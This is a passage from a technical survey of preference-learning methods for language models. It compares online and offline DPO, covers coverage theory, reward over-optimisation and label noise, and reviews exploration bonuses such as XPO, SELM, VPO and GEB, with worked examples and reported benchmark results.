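In most of the experiments above, online training did better than offline training, even when the online judge had learned from the same preference pairs as the offline policy. Researchers have proposed two main reasons. A fixed set of pairs leaves most possible responses unjudged, and offline training does little to keep the policy away from them. A separate judge may also learn more from the same pairs than a policy can. Both advantages can disappear if the judge is wrong about the responses the policy learns to favour.

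### What the preference pairs leave open

Coverage describes how well the training responses represent those that a good policy would give. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and every preference pair in the dataset shows A beating B. Training could then produce either of these policies:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
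| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.589 | 0.33 nats |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.589 | 1.79 nats |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms.) Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, and the DPO loss depends only on this ratio. Policy 1 moves probability from B to A, as a developer would hope, but Policy 2 gives C nine times out of ten, although nobody has compared C with anything.

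The KL penalty in the original objective would be larger for policy 2, which is more than five times as far from the reference model as policy 1. But the DPO loss measures the policy only on responses in the dataset, which doesn't include C. An online run samples from the policy, so under policy 2 it would draw C most of the time, and the penalty would apply to C in full.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalised this difference as a theorem in *The Importance of Online Data*. They measure coverage by dividing a response's probability under some policy by its probability under the reference model, which they assume generated the data. Global coverage requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, while local coverage requires one only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. In the example, the ratio reaches 10 for a policy that always gives C. Among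 policies within 0.33 nats of the reference model, C's probability can rise only to about 0.41, so the ratio is at most about 4.1.

The limit matters because it multiplies any error in the learned rewards. Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas online RLHF needs only local coverage. Their counterexample for DPO also has three responses, but the reference model never gives the third. Suppose the DPO policy's implied rewards for the other two are each 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, this error moves about 9.5% of their probability to the third response, which makes both the KL divergence and the loss in the original objective infinite.

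A real language model gives every text some probability, so the ratio is never infinite, but it can be very large. If the reference model produces C one time in a million, the global limit is 1,000,000. The local limit at 0.33 nats is still about 35,000, so staying close to the reference model is only a partial safeguard. The guarantee for RLHF also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. If they all lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the theorem limits the KL divergence to 20 nats, which would easily allow policy 2.

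Song and colleagues then built a method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), that uses fresh samples only for the KL penalty:

1. Take a batch of preference pairs from the fixed dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample responses from the current policy, without labelling them.
3. Use those samples to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model.
4. Update the policy to lower the DPO loss plus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

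HyPO must generate text during training but needs no reward model. In the example, it would add 0.33λ to policy 1's loss and 1.79λ to policy 2's, so it would favour policy 1.

On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 28.4 to 30.7, although the researchers trained only the last four layers. HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory misses part of online RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better.

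### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues measure coverage from a fixed reference model, but in online training the policy that supplies the samples keeps changing. Suppose people prefer C to both A and B. If the reference model writes the pairs, 18% of them compare C with another response. Once training has raised C's probability to 0.40, the share in the next batch sampled from the policy is 48%, which provides much more evidence about C.

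In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple form of iterative DPO that keeps the original reference model in the loss throughout. If each round's batch of pairs is large enough, the next policy is within a certain distance of the best one. Every policy within that distance has better coverage, so the next batch of the same size leaves a smaller error, and the distance shrinks from round to round. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

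The saving in labels can be large. Let M be the number of pairs needed to get started, which grows as coverage gets worse. Let R be a limit on how far the best policy's parameters can be from the starting ones, and let ε be the error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the results are:

- offline training needs at least M/ε² pairs
- online training needs about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with M or R²/ε² pairs, whichever is larger

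With M = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives 1,000,000 pairs offline and about 40,000 online. Halving ε quadruples the offline figure and adds less than one round online. These figures leave out large constants, so only how they grow is informative.

Both methods need about M pairs before they learn anything. If the starting model almost never writes the best response, M is huge, and fresh samples from the same model don't remove that requirement. Exploration bonuses are one attempt to remove it. Kim and colleagues instead draw half of each batch from a fixed distribution that a developer designs in advance to be as informative as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on coverage, but the developer has to calculate the distribution separately for every prompt.

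Kim and colleagues also warn against replacing the reference model with the latest policy after each round. If every round reached its exact optimum, three rounds would have the same effect as dividing β by three. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 0.2, the better one would get 99.8% of the probability instead of 88%.

The proof covers a simplified kind of policy, whose preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, and it assumes that labels follow people's true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that with any other labeller, the policy converges to that labeller's preferences. Most online training uses a reward model as the labeller.

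### The case for a separate judge

If that reward model learned from the original pairs, it isn't obvious why its labels should help. Swamy and colleagues proved that offline and online training are equivalent in the ideal case, and this holds however poor the coverage is. With the three responses, for example, the pairs don't constrain the reward model's score for C. If the model scores A 0.22 above B and C 0.38 above A, it fits the labels exactly as well as policy 1 does, and online training at β = 0.1 produces policy 2.

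This doesn't contradict the theorem of Song and colleagues, which assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded but places no such limit on the rewards that a policy implies. It does mean that fresh samples alone can't determine how good C is, so online training relies on the reward model to give reasonable scores to responses outside its data.

Swamy and colleagues tested several possible reasons for online training's practical advantage, using Pythia models and summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same pairs. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries formed a preference pair. Every run used the DPO loss and the same settings. Online training still did better when GPT-4o judged the results.

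| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online runs train for longer | Matched the number of updates | Online training still did better |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Used the same regularised loss in every run | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripled the online data by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
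| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained both on samples from one model, with GPT-4o's labels | A round of online training still improved the offline policy |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | Had several kinds of reward model pick the best of N samples | True, but they also judged familiar responses better |

The last result still needs explaining, since the reward model and the policy had the same training data and nearly the same architecture. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model gives one score to a finished text, while a policy has to predict at every token which continuations are likely to end well, even if the rule for judging the result is simple. Offline training searches among all policies for one that fits the preference pairs. Online training first finds a simple rule that fits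 the pairs, then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule.

In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size. They also tried two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. The first was writing two-word summaries, where online training added only about one percentage point to the win rate. The second scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

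Both results fit the hypothesis, but the ROUGE-L result has another explanation. Without access to the person's summary, a reward model will score new text inaccurately, so online training shouldn't help whether or not the hypothesis is true. Swamy and colleagues say they can't conclusively rule out the other factors. If the hypothesis is true, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited preference data. In their experiments it stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew, which they attribute to the dataset still being far too small.

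### Putting the judge's knowledge into offline training

If the judge is responsible for much of the gain, an offline method could learn from a judge without generating new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They relabelled Anthropic's dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter judge, whose scores they treated as correct. They then trained a DPO policy and a separate reward model on the same pairs, both starting from the same smaller model.

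The reward model's probabilities were closer to the true ones than those implied by the DPO policy, and it was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. This may be because the policy fits noise more easily. When the researchers flipped labels at random, only the DPO policy could memorise them. A policy has more ways to fit noise because its output layer is much larger, with a set of weights for every token in its vocabulary.

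Their offline method, DP3O, replaces each all-or-nothing label with a probability. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability p of being better, the target for that pair is

q = α + (1 − α) p

and the loss is

−q log σ(βh) − (1 − q) log( 1 − σ(βh) )

where h is the gap between the two log-ratios, as in DPO. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary DPO loss. With α = 0.5 and a near-tie at p = 0.6, the target is 0.8, and at β = 0.1 the loss is lowest when h is about 14. For a clear win at p = 0.95, the best gap is about 37. The DPO loss would keep falling in both cases as the gap widened, however doubtful the label.

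With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, DP3O 68.0% and iterative DPO 72.7% after three rounds. DP3O closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO in this test, although Zhang and colleagues call it comparable to iterative DPO. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues used a DPO policy as the teacher instead of a reward model, so soft labels alone don't explain the gain. The remaining half of the gap could come from fresh samples, which would also fit the shuffled-data test by Tang and colleagues, where the same online pairs, with the same labels, helped much less in a different order.

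### Why preferred responses can become less probable

Under Policy 2, A's probability also falls from 0.45 to 0.09, even though A wins every comparison. Offline training on real datasets often lowers the probability of preferred responses in the same way, and researchers have suggested several causes.

Before preference optimisation, developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, so it may already match how often they occur. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that if a policy matched those frequencies exactly, any change to it would lower the preferred responses' average log-probability, because no other distribution fits them as well. Song and colleagues doubt that the match is usually so close, because in a typical dataset one model writes both responses, which leaves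 the reference model as close to the rejected responses as to the preferred ones.

Their explanation is that a neural network can't adjust each response separately. Suppose B is brief, A is more detailed, C is more detailed than A by the same amount, and the policy can only learn how much to favour detail. To make A nine times as likely as B, it has to multiply the odds by nine for each step up in detail. Starting from the reference model, that gives A a probability of 0.32, B 0.04 and C 0.64. Both responses in the dataset have become less likely, while C, which nobody judged, has become more likely.

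If people prefer more detail, the policy has correctly generalised to a better response than any in its data. But if C is padded and tedious, the same update has made the policy worse. We can't tell from the preference pairs which has happened.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the fall to the loss itself. Near the start of training, the DPO loss behaves like the sum of two terms. One favours a wider gap h between the winning and losing responses, while the other grows with h² and discourages very wide gaps. When the responses come from the current policy, the second term pushes in the same direction as the KL penalty, so online DPO is regularised as intended.

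When the responses come from the reference model, the h² term also lowers the log-probability of every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones. This effect is zero at first and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, so offline regularisation gets worse as the policy needs it more.

A fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always a bad sign. Rafailov and colleagues found in the scaling-law study that win rates rose at first as this probability fell, and declined only after a certain point.

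### Over-optimisation without a reward model

That decline is called over-optimisation. In RLHF, the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Offline DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy implies a reward for every possible response, and a finite set of preference pairs determines only a tiny part of those rewards. If the policy moves to a response like C and C is bad, a fixed dataset can't correct it.

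Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this happens with direct methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. In the runs with the weakest regularisation, it often peaked within the first quarter of the training data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once. IPO's win rate declined less than the others', with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

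The results fitted a formula that earlier researchers had used for RLHF:

win rate ≈ d (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

Response length accounted for some of the damage. The researchers checked how well a response's length predicted the reward the policy implied for it. The link was much stronger in the smallest model, which had apparently learned a crude preference for longer text. A length penalty changed the results but did not prevent over-optimisation.

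A developer can't easily predict the decline, because neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at classifying preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate among models of the same size. To detect it, the developer has to generate responses at intervals and have someone judge them, which makes offline training somewhat less convenient.

Nguyen and colleagues try to fix the problem without new samples. They multiply the loss for each pair by an importance weight:

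w = [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] × [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

This is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Here it makes the weighted offline loss equal, on average, to the loss on pairs from the current policy, provided that both models can produce the same responses. In the three-response example, the pair of A and B has a weight of 0.36 under policy 1 and 0.004 under policy 2. Once the policy has stopped producing A and B, the pair has too little weight to push it much further towards C.

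The weights can become extreme for long texts. If two 100-token responses each become 10% more probable per token, the weight is nearly 200 million. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap it, which introduces some bias but keeps training stable. (Their formula takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, although the text clearly describes the minimum.) They report less over-optimisation than with the standard losses, especially when β is small. But the correction only limits the influence of old pairs and adds no evidence about whether C is good.

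### When the judge is wrong

Iterative and fully online training do collect judgements on C, but usually from a reward model that wasn't trained on anything like it. Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples favours responses that the reward model overrates. If the samples' true quality and the errors in their scores are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the top response's lead over the others is error. Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias, such as overrating long answers, keeps pushing training in the same direction.

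In iterative DPO, the reward model's bias affects a whole round of pairs before the policy samples again. Between rounds, a developer can inspect the new policy, or collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model. In fully online training, the bias affects every update, and the next samples already reflect it. The KL penalty slows this down, but Rafailov and colleagues note that it has not been enough to prevent over-optimisation in RLHF.

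Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a worse judge by flipping some of the labels in the original dataset. The table shows average win rates against the starting model and the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

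With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still did better than offline DPO. At 45%, it got worse in every round and ended up beating its own starting model in only 17% of comparisons, while offline DPO, trained on the same nearly random labels, still won 52%. The iterative policy had learned its judge's mistakes, whereas the offline policy had learned very little of anything. *CroCo* proposed this mechanism for its Danish results but did not measure it, and flipped labels are a much cruder fault than a reward model working in an unfamiliar language.

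More data won't help if the reward model can't represent what people want, or if the policy can't represent the best way of responding. Theorists call such models misspecified. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Outcome |
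|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one is more flexible than the other | Either can win |

Online DPO has a hidden advantage in this analysis because its new labels come from people's true preferences rather than the faulty reward model. Its win in the fourth row is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with a learned judge.

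Shi and colleagues also compared DPO with reward modelling on limited data, when the reward depends on only a few of many features. With 10,000 preference pairs and 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, their formulas give an error of at least about 1 for DPO and at most about 0.1 for the reward model, ignoring constants. This supports the view that a simple reward is easier to learn directly than through a policy.

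A developer usually can't tell in advance which row applies. Size is one clue, since a reward model much smaller than the policy may miss distinctions that the policy could learn. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 project that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. But in the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, a much smaller reward model performed about as well, so the difficulty of the judgement seems to matter more than the reward model's size.

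## Making a model try responses it would rarely produce

In online training, a judge can only compare responses that the policy has sampled. A response with a probability of 0.001 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws, but few developers draw that many responses to one prompt. In 64 draws, the number *CroCo* used offline, the chance is about 6%. If the probability is one in a million, even 1,000 draws give a chance of only 0.1%.

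Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because new responses come only from the randomness of sampling. It works well enough when the policy can approach a better response gradually, as when a model learns to write shorter answers. The policy may be unable to approach an unusual proof this way, because a judge may rate a near miss no higher than any other failed attempt.

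### How long chance can take

The KL penalty determines which rare responses are worth reaching. If the reference model gives a response probability p, moving the whole policy to that response costs β ln(1/p). Suppose the response's reward exceeds the reference model's average by g. The move then pays off if

p > exp(−g/β)

Sampling a response with probability p takes about 1/p draws, so a worthwhile one can take as many as exp(g/β) draws. With g = 1, that is about 22,000 draws at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

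Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can get stuck in this way. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a case with only two possible responses in which online DPO can easily stay well short of the best policy for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only 6 at β = 0.05, and the theorem doesn't cover the common default of β = 0.1. Offline and iterative DPO also fail in this case. The result matters most to developers who want the policy to move far from its starting point.

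### Optimism under uncertainty

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism under uncertainty, in which the learner acts as if an option's value is high when the data leave that value uncertain. The learner then either earns the high reward or gets evidence that corrects its guess.

In simple problems, the learner keeps a confidence interval for the value of each option and picks the option with the highest upper end. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out that such intervals are extremely difficult to construct for neural networks. Their method instead favours, among reward functions that fit the preference pairs about equally well, one under which the best possible policy would score highest.

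In the earlier example with three possible responses, nobody has judged C. An optimistic fit gives C a high reward, so the policy starts to produce C, and the judge can then compare it with the others.

### XPO, term by term

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) builds this kind of optimism into the DPO loss. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
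2. Have a judge pick the better response, and add the pair to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
3. Find the policy that minimises the loss below over the whole collection.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The loss is

sum over pairs of −log σ(βh) + α × sum over reference samples of log π(y_ref | x)

The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss, where h is the difference between the two log-ratios. In the second sum, y_ref is the response the reference model generated in step 1, and α sets the strength of the exploration bonus. With α = 0, the method is almost the same as online DPO.

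Minimising the second sum makes the reference model's usual responses less probable. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other responses become more probable. The DPO loss limits which ones, because it rises when responses that lost their comparisons become more probable.

In the earlier example, policy 1 mostly gives A, and policy 2 gives C nine times out of ten.

| | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Average log-probability of reference samples | Best achievable value under the implied rewards |
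|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.589 | −1.41 | 0.046 |
| Policy 2 | 0.589 | −3.17 | 0.222 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies, so the bonus makes training favour policy 2, whereas HyPO's extra KL penalty made it favour policy 1. Trying C is less risky here than in offline training because the judge checks C in the next round.

The last column shows why the bonus counts as optimism. Mei and colleagues start from the fact that the best achievable value for a reward function is β log Z(x), and that for every response

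β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the optimal policy for that reward. Preference pairs determine rewards only up to a constant, so we can set the average reward of the reference model's responses to zero. Averaging the equation over those responses then gives

best achievable value = −β × average of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Lowering the log-probability of reference samples is therefore the same as choosing a reward function with a higher best achievable value.

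Suppose α = 0.01 and the judge now prefers A to C. The bonus gives policy 2 an advantage of about 0.018 per reference sample, but this comparison adds about 0.24 more to policy 2's DPO loss than to policy 1's. One such comparison outweighs the advantage from 13 samples, so a few verdicts against C are enough to move the policy back toward policy 1.

The source of the samples in step 1 also matters. If both responses came from policy 2, 81% of the pairs would compare C with itself, and only 18% would compare C with A or B. Taking one response from the reference model instead raises the share comparing C with A or B to 82%. Xie and colleagues warn that when β is small, a method that samples both responses from the current policy can explore too little, even if the reference model has good coverage.

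### What the guarantee covers

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within ε of the best policy after a number of comparisons proportional to C_cov/ε², ignoring several other factors. The coverability, C_cov, replaces the reference model's coverage. It is the largest factor by which any candidate policy's probability for a response can exceed that response's probability under a single distribution, chosen to make this factor as small as possible.

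In the earlier case, the reference model produces C one time in a million, which gives it a factor of 1,000,000. A distribution that gives each of the three responses a probability of one third has a factor of only 3. XPO's guarantee depends on the smaller number, so a poor starting model does not by itself make exploration slow. Real text allows an enormous number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useful only if the candidate policies overlap enough for one distribution to cover them all, and the theorem doesn't show how much they overlap.

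The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the set of candidate policies includes the best one, and that no policy's log-ratio to the reference model exceeds a fixed limit. It also assumes that step 3 finds the exact minimum of the loss. The bonus makes this difficult because the loss can have many local minima, even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β falls, which is also when deliberate exploration matters most.

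The theorem therefore limits the number of labels but not the amount of computation, which probably still depends heavily on the base model. The bonus penalises familiar responses without identifying which others to try. In practice, training adjusts the base model in small steps, so what it has already learned largely determines which other responses become more likely. The judge's verdicts are informative if those responses are fluent, but if they are gibberish, the developer has paid for labels that teach the policy little.

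### SELM and VPO

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month, introduced SELM, which adds nearly the same bonus to iterative DPO. SELM replaces the reference model with the newest policy after each round, so its bonus discourages what the policy itself wrote recently, while XPO's continues to discourage responses typical of the starting model. Kim and colleagues warned that replacing the reference model weakens the KL penalty, which may help exploration but also makes over-optimisation more likely.

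SELM also gets its pairs differently. For each prompt, a small preference model ranks one new sample alongside the two responses in a public dataset, and training uses the best and worst of the three. Zhang and colleagues use Xie and colleagues' technique to prove a guarantee, but it applies to a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than to the version they tested.

VPO, a method from Mei and colleagues, generalises XPO's bonus by averaging log π(y | x) over responses from any fixed distribution, called the calibration policy. When the calibration policy is the reference model, the online version of VPO has the same bonus as XPO.

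VPO can also be used offline by reversing the sign of the bonus, which makes it pessimistic. The policy then moves towards the calibration policy's responses, which makes sense when there is no new feedback to correct mistakes. In the three-response example, offline VPO favours policy 1. If the calibration policy produces the preferred responses in the dataset, the result is roughly DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on those responses. The guarantees for both versions assume that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features.

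### How much XPO and SELM add

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds, with two responses per prompt and a separate preference model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues used SELM to train two models, also for three rounds. Both teams compared their results with iterative DPO under the same settings. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, except for one row that shows scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts.

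| Method and starting model | Before | Iterative DPO | With the bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 | +2.0 |
| XPO, same model, Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | +2.3 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B-SFT | 8.0 | 22.2 | 24.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 33.2 | 34.7 | +1.5 |

SELM's abstract reports that the method "significantly boosts" performance, and its results show a gain of 16.24 points for Zephyr. Iterative DPO without the bonus accounts for 14.18 of those points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, iterative DPO peaked at 33.9 after its second round, within one point of SELM's best round.

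Xie and colleagues caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than any difference in the table. All four differences are in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging, but they don't establish that the bonus helps.

XPO also scored higher than iterative DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 76.0 against 72.9 after three rounds. But after the first round XPO had scored 76.6 and iterative DPO 77.8, so the bonus seems to have prevented a decline in mathematics without improving the model's performance.

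An obvious alternative to XPO is to draw more samples per prompt. A publicly released model from the same pipeline was trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, better than XPO on one test and worse on the other. XPO needed a quarter as many responses, which matters if judging them is expensive.

### When an exploration bonus isn't optimistic

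Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual theory behind these methods doesn't produce optimism at all. They analyse the general recipe, which fits a reward model to the preference pairs and adds a bonus equal to the best achievable value. They prove that, with a KL penalty, training with this bonus leads to the same set of policies as training without it. One way to see why is:

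1. The best achievable value is β log Z(x).
2. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt raises this value by c.
3. The same change leaves the differences between rewards alone, so neither the preference loss nor the optimal policy changes.
4. Training can therefore earn as large a bonus as it likes without changing what the policy writes.

The recipe can do harm when a method replaces the usual KL divergence with another measure of distance. With forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, the bonus becomes the average log-ratio on reference samples. Maximising this bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which is the opposite of what XPO's term does.

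The argument is correct about the recipe, but the losses that XPO, SELM and VPO use avoid the problem. Mei and colleagues noticed that the constant was arbitrary and used the calibration policy to fix its value. SELM measures rewards relative to the average for reference responses, which has the same effect. Li and colleagues treat these steps as practical adaptations and show that all three implemented bonuses fit their framework.

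That framework begins with a condition. The rarer a response has been in the data so far, the more the bonus should favour raising its probability. The reference model stands in for the policies that supplied the data. To meet the condition, Li and colleagues add a term to the reward that depends on the reference model and offsets the pull of the penalty. With the usual KL penalty, the resulting General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is proportional to

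average of u( π(y | x) ) over reference samples

where u can be any function that stays above 1 and falls as the response's probability rises. Choosing u = 1 − log π(y | x) gives the term in XPO and SELM. The new options include u = 2 − π(y | x) and u = 1/π(y | x). In practice, the researchers apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't make preferred responses less probable.

They then compared the methods over three rounds of training, using the same reward model to supply the preferences. The scores are win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts.

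| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

SELM, XPO and VPO each did better than iterative DPO on one model and worse on the other. GEB did better on both, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, its three versions scored 24.9, 26.1 and 28.3 with the Llama model, compared with 25.7 for iterative DPO. The policies wrote more responses to which the reference model assigned low probability, but the variety of their wording barely changed. With DPO, 27.0% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 26.9% to 27.4% with GEB.

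The gains were larger on difficult mathematics. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000. An automatic checker graded the attempts, and each preference pair contained one correct and one wrong response. The scores below are pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem is correct.

| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
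|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| GEB, three versions | 92.8 to 93.0 | 64.6 to 65.8 | 28.2 to 29.5 |

This is the best evidence so far that a bonus helps on problems the starting model seldom answers correctly, which is where theory predicts it should help. The gain on AIME 2025 is fewer than two of its 30 problems, but the OlympiadBench result is more convincing. A problem could contribute a pair only if a correct response to it already existed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the bonus can help the model find solutions it could never otherwise produce.

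### When one response nearly always wins

Another weakness of XPO's guarantee is that the number of comparisons it requires grows with exp(4R), where R is the range of possible rewards. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by almost 9 million. Xie and colleagues called this kind of exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of comparisons needed to tell two good responses apart depends on which responses the judge compares. Suppose two good responses score 5 and 6 reward points above a weak one. They beat the weak response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 comparisons of each against the weak response. If the judge compares the good responses directly, the better one wins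 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. If they were 10 and 11 points ahead of the weak response, telling them apart by comparing each with it would take about 300,000 comparisons per response.

XPO compares the policy's responses with the reference model's throughout training. As the policy improves, its responses are preferred in nearly every comparison, so the labels become less informative. But sampling both responses from the current policy instead brings back the exploration problem that Xie and colleagues warned about.

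The solution from Chen and colleagues, called SE-POPO, updates the comparison policy occasionally:

1. Choose a fixed policy, the sampler, to write the second response in each pair.
2. Train for many rounds against this sampler, with a bonus for exploration.
3. Make the trained policy the new sampler and repeat.

SE-POPO also changes the bonus. XPO favours reward functions under which some policy could earn a very high reward, whereas SE-POPO favours those under which the policy would often beat the sampler. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so the bonus can't keep growing as the assumed rewards get larger.

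Win rates can still guide the policy to high rewards because the sampler improves along with it. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 point above the sampler's, its shortfall from the best reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. The number of comparisons needed then grows as a power of R instead of exponentially. This improvement should matter most for questions with a single correct answer, where a correct response wins almost every comparison. Chen and colleagues also report better results than iterative DPO and earlier exploration methods.

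### Random rewards and cyclic preferences

Randomness can replace optimism for exploration. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) fit a reward function to the comparisons collected so far, then randomly sample another near it. The samples vary most in directions where the data are sparse, so untested behaviour sometimes gets a high reward and the next policy tries it. The judge compares the new policy's behaviour with the previous policy's.

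This avoids an intractable optimisation that many optimistic methods require. The proof assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can find a good policy for any reward drawn. Like XPO's, the guarantee gets exponentially weaker as the range of rewards grows.

All the methods so far assume that each response has a single hidden reward, which rules out cyclic preferences like those of the three raters described earlier. An alternative is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, once the KL penalties are included. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard iterative method for finding one can also need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β.

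Here a policy must explore possible opponents as well as good responses, since a rare response might beat it. Nan and colleagues address this by training a second policy to find opponents against which the main policy's performance is still uncertain, and they use its responses for comparison. They also add a term that makes the main policy's own recent responses more probable, which keeps training stable. XPO uses a similar-looking term for the opposite purpose, to make familiar responses less probable. Nan and colleagues report that a practical version of their method, tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with.

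### Bonuses for whole responses

For language models, all these methods explore complete responses. The log-probability in the bonus includes any reasoning trace, so a long trace can affect the bonus far more than a short answer does.

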